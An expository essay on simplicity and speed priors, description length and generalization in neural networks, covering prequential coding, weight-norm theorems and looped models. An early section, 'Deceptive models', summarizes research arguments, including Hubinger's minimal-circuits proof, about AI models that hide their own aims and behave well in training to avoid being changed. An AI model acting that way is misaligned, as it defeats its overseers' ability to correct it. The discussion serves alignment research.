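The same trade-off arises when we train an AI system to answer questions. Suppose a neural network predicts how patients will respond to treatment, and we train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions about what the first has computed. We can check its answers only in cases that doctors understand. One possible reporter, the direct translator, turns the first network's information into answers. Another, the human imitator, predicts what a doctor would say. Both give the same answers on the training cases, but only the translator gives the right answer where a doctor would be mistaken.

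Christiano, Xu and Ajeya Cotra suggested that penalizing computation might favour the translator. The imitator has to simulate a person's reasoning for every question, while the translator can look up results that the first network has calculated. Hubinger is sceptical because, if the first network contains far more knowledge than a person has, finding the right information in it could take longer than simulating the person. The translator could also be much longer than the imitator, and we can't stop counting length, because a penalty on time alone would favour a table of memorized answers.

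The table below uses invented figures. The imitator takes 10,000 bits and $2^{30}$ steps, the translator takes 10,100 bits and $2^{20}$ steps, and the stored answers take a million bits and $2^{10}$ steps. Lower scores are better.

| Time penalty | Human imitator | Direct translator | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1,000,000 |
| $\log_2$ of steps | 10,030 | 10,120 | 1,000,010 |
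| One bit per million steps | 11,074 | 10,101 | 1,000,000 |
| One bit per step | about 1.07 billion | 1,058,676 | 1,001,024 |

The logarithmic penalty is too small to change the winner, and a penalty of one bit per step is too large. The translator wins at any rate from one bit per ten million steps to slightly less than one bit per step. In practice we wouldn't know the lengths or running times, and there might be no suitable rate. If the translator were longer than a million bits, the stored answers would be shorter and faster, so no penalty would make the translator win.

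Hubinger considers using circuit size to avoid choosing a rate. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, so its number of gates measures both the length of its description and the total computation it does. A circuit that stores a table of a million answers may need only about 20 layers of gates to look one up, but it needs on the order of a million gates to store them all. Counting gates therefore penalizes memorization much more than counting layers does. Hubinger doesn't know whether counting gates would favour the translator.

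### Deceptive models

A time penalty might also help against what AI safety researchers call a deceptive model, which has its own aims but behaves well during training so that we don't change it. Such a model has to do its task and also work out that good behaviour serves its aims, which takes extra computation.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that counting both time and length would help to avoid deceptive models. A deceptive model could be short but slow if it worked out each time whether it was still in training. It could save time by using a ready-made check, but the check would make it longer. An honest model needs neither the extra time nor the extra length. Ordinary training already tends to favour simple models, so we would only have to add the time penalty. We could allow the model very little computation at first and raise the limit until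 it performs well enough. However, repeated training would take a lot of compute, and a single increase in the limit might admit both honest and deceptive models.

Hubinger objects that the deceptive model may still be shorter overall, and that it could store its conclusion about good behaviour instead of working it out again. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* reports his view that deceptive models are slower but simpler, and that training models to use less computation would make them perform worse than their competitors. These arguments concern models that nobody has built, and none of the posts tests them by training models with and without a time penalty.

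Hubinger's other objection, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), includes a proof. He considers the circuit with the fewest gates that performs well enough on average across a set of tasks. Suppose this circuit works by searching for a suitable model and then running it, and that on one task it finds a deceptive model. We can combine the tasks into a single task that begins by choosing one of them at random. A circuit's expected performance on the combined task equals its average performance on the original ones, so the same circuit is still the smallest that performs well enough, and it sometimes behaves deceptively.

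One commenter notes that the proof is valid for any kind of behaviour because it uses no facts about deception or search. The argument therefore depends on whether a suitable set of tasks exists. Hubinger thinks one may, because the quickest search for a model would not look for the fastest model. It would probably find a simple one, which might be deceptive even though the circuit that found it has no spare gates.

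Another commenter asks why the smallest circuit would search when it could contain the finished models. Hubinger answers that storing a separate solution for every task takes more gates as the number of tasks grows, while a general learning method stays the same size. His example is finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve, where it is hard to do better than repeatedly stepping downhill. The commenter thinks a combination of good shortcuts might still be smaller than a general search, and Hubinger's theorem doesn't rule that out.

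## What neural networks show about size and computation

Nobody has built the minimal circuits in Hubinger's argument, but researchers have trained many ordinary neural networks and measured how well they predict new data. A network often has far more parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets) than examples to learn from. It often does well on examples it has never seen, even though it could memorize every training example. Whether this contradicts Occam's razor, as MDL states it, depends on how many bits it takes to describe the trained network, which can be far fewer than its parameters take up.

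### Parameters and description length

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares ways to encode the labels of two standard image collections. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the images, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. Listing them takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, per label, for a total of 199,000 bits for MNIST and 166,000 for CIFAR-10. Alice could instead send a trained network that predicts the labels. At the usual 32 bits per parameter, one good network for CIFAR-10 takes more than 428 million bits, over 2,500 times as many as the list. Pruning and rounding the weights of such networks still leaves more than 14 million bits.

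Counted this way, the network is much worse than no model at all. But Alice doesn't have to send the weights. She can use prequential coding, the procedure behind Finzi and colleagues' simpler estimate of epiplexity. Alice encodes each label with a network trained on the earlier labels, and Bob keeps up by training an identical network. The total length is the sum of the log losses:

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

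Suppose the lamp sensor from the first example reports 1 seven times in a row. A simple learner might give the next 1 a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after seeing $k$ ones in $n$ readings. Its forecasts are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8, which multiply to 1/8, so the seven readings take 3 bits instead of 7. Most of those bits come early, with 1 bit for the first reading and only 0.19 for the last. If the readings were 1001011, the same learner would need 8.1 bits, because they have no steady tendency for it to learn.

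Blier and Ollivier used this code to send the MNIST labels in 4,100 bits, 2 per cent of the length of the plain list, and the CIFAR-10 labels in 45,300 bits, 27 per cent of the length of the plain list. The CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93.3 per cent of new images, slightly more than the network whose weights took 428 million bits. Large networks can therefore be good models by the MDL standard.

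These figures leave out the training program, which Alice and Bob agree on in advance. At eight bits per character, 4,100 bits is about 510 characters, and a program that trains a network could easily be longer. Adding its length would matter less for larger datasets, and the same program can be used for many datasets. The figures also leave out computation, because prequential coding doesn't count the work Bob does to retrain the network as the labels arrive.

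A large enough network can also memorize randomly assigned image labels, but memorizing them doesn't make their description shorter. Blier and Ollivier tried both true and random labels on MNIST with another code, which stores each weight only as precisely as necessary. With the true labels, the code was shorter than the plain list, and about half of its length described the weights. With random labels, it ended up as long as the plain list, and the weights contained no information about the labels.

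### Does a shorter code mean better generalization?

Good compression of the training labels would be more useful if it also predicted how well the network will do on new data. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined whether it does, using the regret, which is the prequential length minus the log loss of the final network on the same labels. In the lamp example, the learner gives a 1 a probability of 8/9 after all seven readings. If it had used that probability from the start, encoding the readings would have taken 1.2 bits, so the regret is 1.8 bits, the extra length that comes from having to learn the probability along the way.

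Yang and colleagues connect the regret to the description length of the final weights $\theta$. Suppose training always produces the same weights from the same data. Their theorem then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \;\ge\; H(\theta \mid X),$$

where $H(\theta \mid X)$ is the average number of bits needed to state the weights in the best code for networks that this training method produces on the images $X$. The theorem has a condition. The probability that the final network gives to its training labels must be at least the probability that those were the labels, judged from the images and the weights.

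This condition requires the first set of probabilities to be at least as large as the second for every possible labelling. Each set adds up to one, so this can happen only if the two are identical. Without the condition, the regret may be larger or smaller than the description length. It is larger if the early forecasts waste more bits than the final network does, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

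They also derive a limit on the error rate for new data, but as stated it never excludes any error rate. Their proof takes a fixed set of $m+n$ examples, picks $m$ at random for training and tests on the rest. It counts the information needed to state which examples were picked, so it can exclude only outcomes less likely than any single split. Suppose a network is right about every training example and wrong about every test example. Exactly one split puts all $n$ errors in the test set, so even this outcome is too likely for the theorem to exclude.

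The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorems. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 kinds of object, varying the depth and training settings. On CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error rates. The best rival measure had a correlation of 0.72, and an estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data had a correlation of 0.08. The regret's correlation was also above 0.9 on CIFAR-100, although three networks that had barely learned the training images had a negative regret, which can't be a description length.

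Prequential coding scores each block of labels before the network trains on it, so the code length already measures how well the network generalizes from smaller samples. A strong correlation between code length and later generalization is therefore less surprising than it would be for a measure taken from the finished weights alone. The study didn't cover transformers or language data.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

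A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, point out that it resembles prequential coding. During training, the model predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, and the total log loss equals the prequential length of the sequence. Training on many tasks therefore rewards a model for quickly finding a rule in each prompt that predicts the rest.

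To test this, they compared two networks with the same design. One learned to predict new examples, while the other, the control, learned to reproduce labels that had already appeared in its prompt. The tasks included fitting straight lines and combinations of waves, and playing a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. With short prompts, the network trained to predict new examples made smaller errors on every task. The difference disappeared with long prompts, as MDL would suggest, because the data then make up most of the total description. In a separate test with 15 noisy points on a curve, the control fitted needlessly complicated polynomials.

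In-context learning is also limited by computation. On Mastermind with plenty of data, an ordinary network trained from scratch on each new code did better than one that learned from the prompt. Elmoznino and colleagues note that a transformer fits the examples in its prompt in a single pass, whereas ordinary training can run for as long as necessary. They suggest giving in-context learners a variable amount of computation. They also found that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did worse at Mastermind than a baseline that used only the overall frequency of each answer.

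If the training tasks were drawn from the Solomonoff prior, a perfect learner of this kind would make Solomonoff's predictions. Real networks only come close, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much that matters. Suppose the network's average log loss exceeds the ideal by $\eta$ bits in total. For a process whose prior weight is $w$, the limit on its squared errors grows from about $\log_2(1/w)$ to about

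$$\log_2(1/w) + \eta/w.$$

With a weight of one in a million and an $\eta$ of 0.001 bits, that is an increase from 20 to 1,020. Li and Teng prove that some predictors do make errors this large, but that the average extra error over all processes, weighted by the prior, is only proportional to $\eta$. A network can therefore do almost as well as the ideal on common kinds of data and fail badly on rare ones.

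### Is parsimony losing its hold?

In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), Dubova, Chandramouli and 13 co-authors, including Grünwald, conclude from the success of large models that parsimony is not a universal guide in science. They distinguish two senses in which a model can be parsimonious. It can have few components, such as causes or variables, or it can be inflexible, meaning that it could fit only a narrow range of data. Quantum electrodynamics has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is parsimonious only in the second sense.

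Dubova and colleagues give an example that uses noisy data from a cubic curve. A straight line fits badly and a polynomial of degree 20 fits the noise, but one of degree 1,000 predicts about as well as the cubic. The usual explanation is that the fitting method picks out a smooth curve from the vast number that pass through the points. Counting coefficients ignores this limit on which curves we would get. The example is therefore strong evidence against judging a model by its number of parameters. It is much weaker evidence against description length, which can take the fitting method into account, as prequential coding does. Dubova and colleagues list description length among the ways to measure inflexibility.

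Another objection is that a simple model may be wrong because someone simplified it by making a false assumption. For example, aspirin has many effects on the body, so a model that assumes it has no side effects is simpler but probably predicts worse. MDL handles this case only if the data or the code chosen in advance reflects what we know about aspirin.

Scientists sometimes train a complex model to imitate a simple one because the complex one runs faster. For example, one neural network predicts the solutions of an equation for chemical reactions that would otherwise require slow simulation. As in weather forecasting, the shorter description, here the equation, takes more computation, so scientists can't decide which of the two to use just by preferring simple models.

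### What a penalty on weights measures

Engineers usually train networks with weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. One theorem relates penalties of this kind to program length, but another relates them to circuit size.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers a transformer that feeds its output back into itself as many times as it likes before it halts. Each weight is a multiple of some fixed amount $\delta$, up to a maximum. For any function $f$ that a program can compute on every input, the theorem gives

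$$\min_\theta \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where the minimum is over networks that compute $f$. If every non-zero weight has the smallest size, $\delta$, the left side just counts them. The sign $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one as $K(f)$ grows.

The proof translates networks into programs and programs into networks. A program can describe a network by listing its non-zero weights, using about $\log_2 N$ bits to give the position of each of $N$ such weights. A network can also store a program in the pattern of its zero and non-zero weights, then read it out and run it. Each weight's position can therefore hold roughly $\log_2 K$ bits, which explains the logarithm in the formula.

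The two sides converge slowly. For a program of $2^{20}$ bits, the formula gives about 52,000 non-zero weights, but Musat's construction needs about 390,000 to store the program, plus some more to read it. The theorem describes the limit and doesn't give accurate figures for networks of ordinary size.

Running time is missing from the formula because the network uses the same weights on every loop, so a billion loops need no more weights than ten. Scratch memory is missing too, because the network's working space grows by one position per loop without needing more weights. If we could find the network with the smallest weights, we would be counting only length, not time or memory.

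*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies residual networks, or ResNets, which run once from the first layer to the last, with each layer adding a correction to the previous layer's output. The penalty on each weight is its size multiplied by roughly how much it affects the network's output. If these penalties add up to $R$, we can remove all but about $(R/\varepsilon)^2$ of the connections while changing the output by only about $\varepsilon$. With $R = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about a million connections remain, however large the original network was. We can then turn this smaller network into a circuit of logic gates.

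Jacot also shows how to turn circuits into ResNets. Combining the two directions, he proves that the network with the lowest penalty corresponds to a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest circuit had 1,000 gates, this one might have a million.

| | Musat | Jacot |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer that can loop without limit | ResNet that uses each layer once |
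| Penalty | Size of the weights | Size of the weights, adjusted for their effect on the output |
| What it approximates | Program length divided by its logarithm | Number of gates, to within a square |
| Running time | Unrestricted | At most about the number of gates |
| Scratch memory | Unrestricted | At most about the number of gates |

The answers differ because a looping network stores a rule once and applies it repeatedly, while a circuit needs a new copy of the gates for each application. Jacot notes that circuit size is a poor guide when the best rule runs for far more steps than it has bits.

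The three programs from the first section illustrate this. At one gate per step, a circuit that carried out the quick rule would need about 34 million gates, while one that stored the million-bit string would need about a million. Unless someone found a shortcut, the stored string would have the smallest circuit of the three, even though both rules are shorter programs.

A language model is somewhere between the two. To produce one token, it runs once through a fixed number of layers, like Jacot's networks. When it writes out its reasoning, it takes its own output as input and reuses the same weights for each new token. Musat cites proofs that this lets a transformer run any program. Whether training penalizes computation may therefore depend on how much reasoning we let the model write out.

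Neither theorem shows that training finds the best network. Jacot proves that his measure of circuit size is nearly convex for functions so hard to approximate that halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Convex problems are usually easy to solve by moving step by step towards a lower penalty, so this is encouraging, but he leaves a proof that training succeeds to future work. Musat's theorem also covers only the best possible network, and it assumes that we set the strength of weight decay to suit the task. He finds that choosing weights independently at random does not reproduce the Solomonoff prior. As the network grows, either small total weights become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever outputs anything.

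Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tested whether training could find a short description. They designed a penalty for transformers that approaches program length as the limits on running time and memory rise. They built by hand a network that solved a simple algorithmic task, and the penalty favoured it over networks that generalized less well. But starting from random weights, the usual training methods never found a solution that simple.

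### Small networks that run many times

A small network that reuses its weights in a loop might do the work of a large one by running for longer. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, tried this with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has two layers and 7 million parameters. It starts with a draft answer and a working state. It updates the working state several times, uses the result to revise the answer, and repeats. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes up to 16 rounds of improvement.

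TRM solved 45 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids, and 8 per cent of the harder ones in ARC-AGI-2. That was better than most large language models of the time, with less than 0.01 per cent of their parameters. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that, besides its loops, TRM depended on many altered copies of the training puzzles, on correcting its answer at every round of training, and on combining several attempts at each test puzzle. TRM was also a specialist, whereas the language models could do many other things.

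Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, trained several small networks on altered copies of 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles and tested them on 422,786 others. Their version of the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) had about 5 million parameters and ran 21 times in each of 16 rounds, or 336 times per puzzle. It solved 88.3 per cent of the test puzzles. A network of the same depth that never reused a weight would need about 1.7 billion parameters.

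They then simplified TRM, which keeps its answer and its working state separate. Their version, STRM, keeps a single state in which some parts change quickly and others slowly, and it reads the answer only from the slow parts. With the same number of parameters and the same computation, STRM solved 3.8 percentage points more of the puzzles than TRM. A single state without these changes did far worse, solving over 99 per cent of the training puzzles but at most 57.4 per cent of the test puzzles. Networks of equal size and running time can therefore generalize very differently.

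More running time can still improve a network after training, without adding parameters. Glass and colleagues cite a study in which TRM solved a growing share of hard Sudokus as it ran for many more loops than in training. In another, TRM reached 98.75 per cent by making many slightly different attempts and choosing among them.

Even TRM is far from the shortest description of a Sudoku solver. At 32 bits each, its 5 million parameters take up 160 million bits, but a program of a few hundred characters can solve any Sudoku by trying numbers and backing up when it gets stuck. Researchers train networks on such puzzles to study how the networks learn, not to get a compact solver.

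### How much a loop is worth in a language model

Language is a harder test, because predicting text takes knowledge of many facts as well as reasoning. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 language models in which a middle block of layers ran one, two, four or eight times. They made the block shorter as the number of loops rose, so every model ran through 20 layers in total. Models of the same width therefore used about the same computation per token, but those with more loops had fewer parameters.

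They fitted the log loss on new text with the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number in the looped block, $r$ is the number of loops and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. The important one is $\varphi$, because running a block four times would be as good as having four separate blocks if $\varphi$ were 1, while the extra loops would achieve nothing if it were 0.

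The estimate was 0.46, with a likely range of 0.41 to 0.53. A block looped four times is worth about 1.9 blocks, and a block looped eight times is worth about 2.6. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops therefore predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters. The table compares the two. The memory figures are estimated from the models' widths and cover the intermediate results that a model keeps for each earlier token.

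| Model | Parameters | Computation per token | Scratch memory per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 580 million | 1 | 1 |
| Four loops | 410 million | about 1.7 | about 1.3 |

Looping saves 29 per cent of the parameters but takes about 70 per cent more computation and 30 per cent more scratch memory. That might be worthwhile on a phone with little storage, but a company that answers billions of questions would probably prefer the ordinary model, which needs less computation. The extra running time would add only 0.8 bits to the Levin complexity, so the looped model would have the lower total if the saving in parameters shortened the description by even one bit.

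The exchange rate $\varphi$ depends on how the model is built and trained. Training only the last few loops directly, which engineers often do to save computation, lowered it to 0.38. Giving the model several parallel channels to carry information from one loop to the next raised it to 0.65.

### Facts that computation can't supply

Schwethelm and colleagues cite comparisons between looped and ordinary models with the same computing budget. The looped models did worse on questions that depend on stored knowledge, but matched or beat the ordinary models on tests of reasoning.

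Kolmogorov complexity explains why. A telephone number with ten random digits takes about 33 bits to state, so a million of them take about 33 million bits. No rule generates them, so a model that has never stored a number can't work it out by computing for longer. Musat's theorem implies that a looped network also needs more non-zero weights to store more incompressible data, however many times it loops. By contrast, the solution to a Sudoku follows from the clues, so a small model with enough time can find it.

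Many questions require both stored facts and computation. To estimate how long a train journey takes, a model needs the distance and the speed, and then has to divide. More thinking helps with the division but doesn't provide a missing distance. If we put the distance in the prompt, the prompt has to supply the bits that the weights lack.

The same limit should apply when a language model writes out its reasoning instead of looping internally. Pass's experiment with hints couldn't test this, because its school mathematics problems mostly required derivation rather than facts the model lacked.

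### Which cost predicts generalization?

Of the three costs, only description length predicted generalization well in these experiments. The regret of a prequential code closely tracked how well hundreds of image networks generalized, although part of that correlation holds by construction. Parameter count is a poor predictor because the same number of parameters can encode either a general rule or memorized answers. The Sudoku networks show this most clearly, and it would be useful to know whether their prequential code lengths differ in the same way as their test scores.

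Looped models improve when they run for longer, which shows that computation is useful but doesn't test a speed prior. A speed prior implies that if two models have the same length and fit the data equally well, the slower one is less likely to be right. To test that, we would need pairs of networks with equal code lengths and equal training errors but different numbers of loops. Yang and colleagues trained networks of different depths, and so different running times, but they didn't report whether depth predicted generalization after controlling for the regret.

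None of these studies tested scratch memory separately. STRM generalizes better than TRM while carrying one state between steps instead of two, but it also updates and reads its state differently. Glass and colleagues cite another looped network that failed at hard Sudokus until it had extra tokens to use as memory, and the parallel channels in the language models also let each loop pass on more information. In both cases the networks with more memory did better, but the added parts also changed how they processed information.
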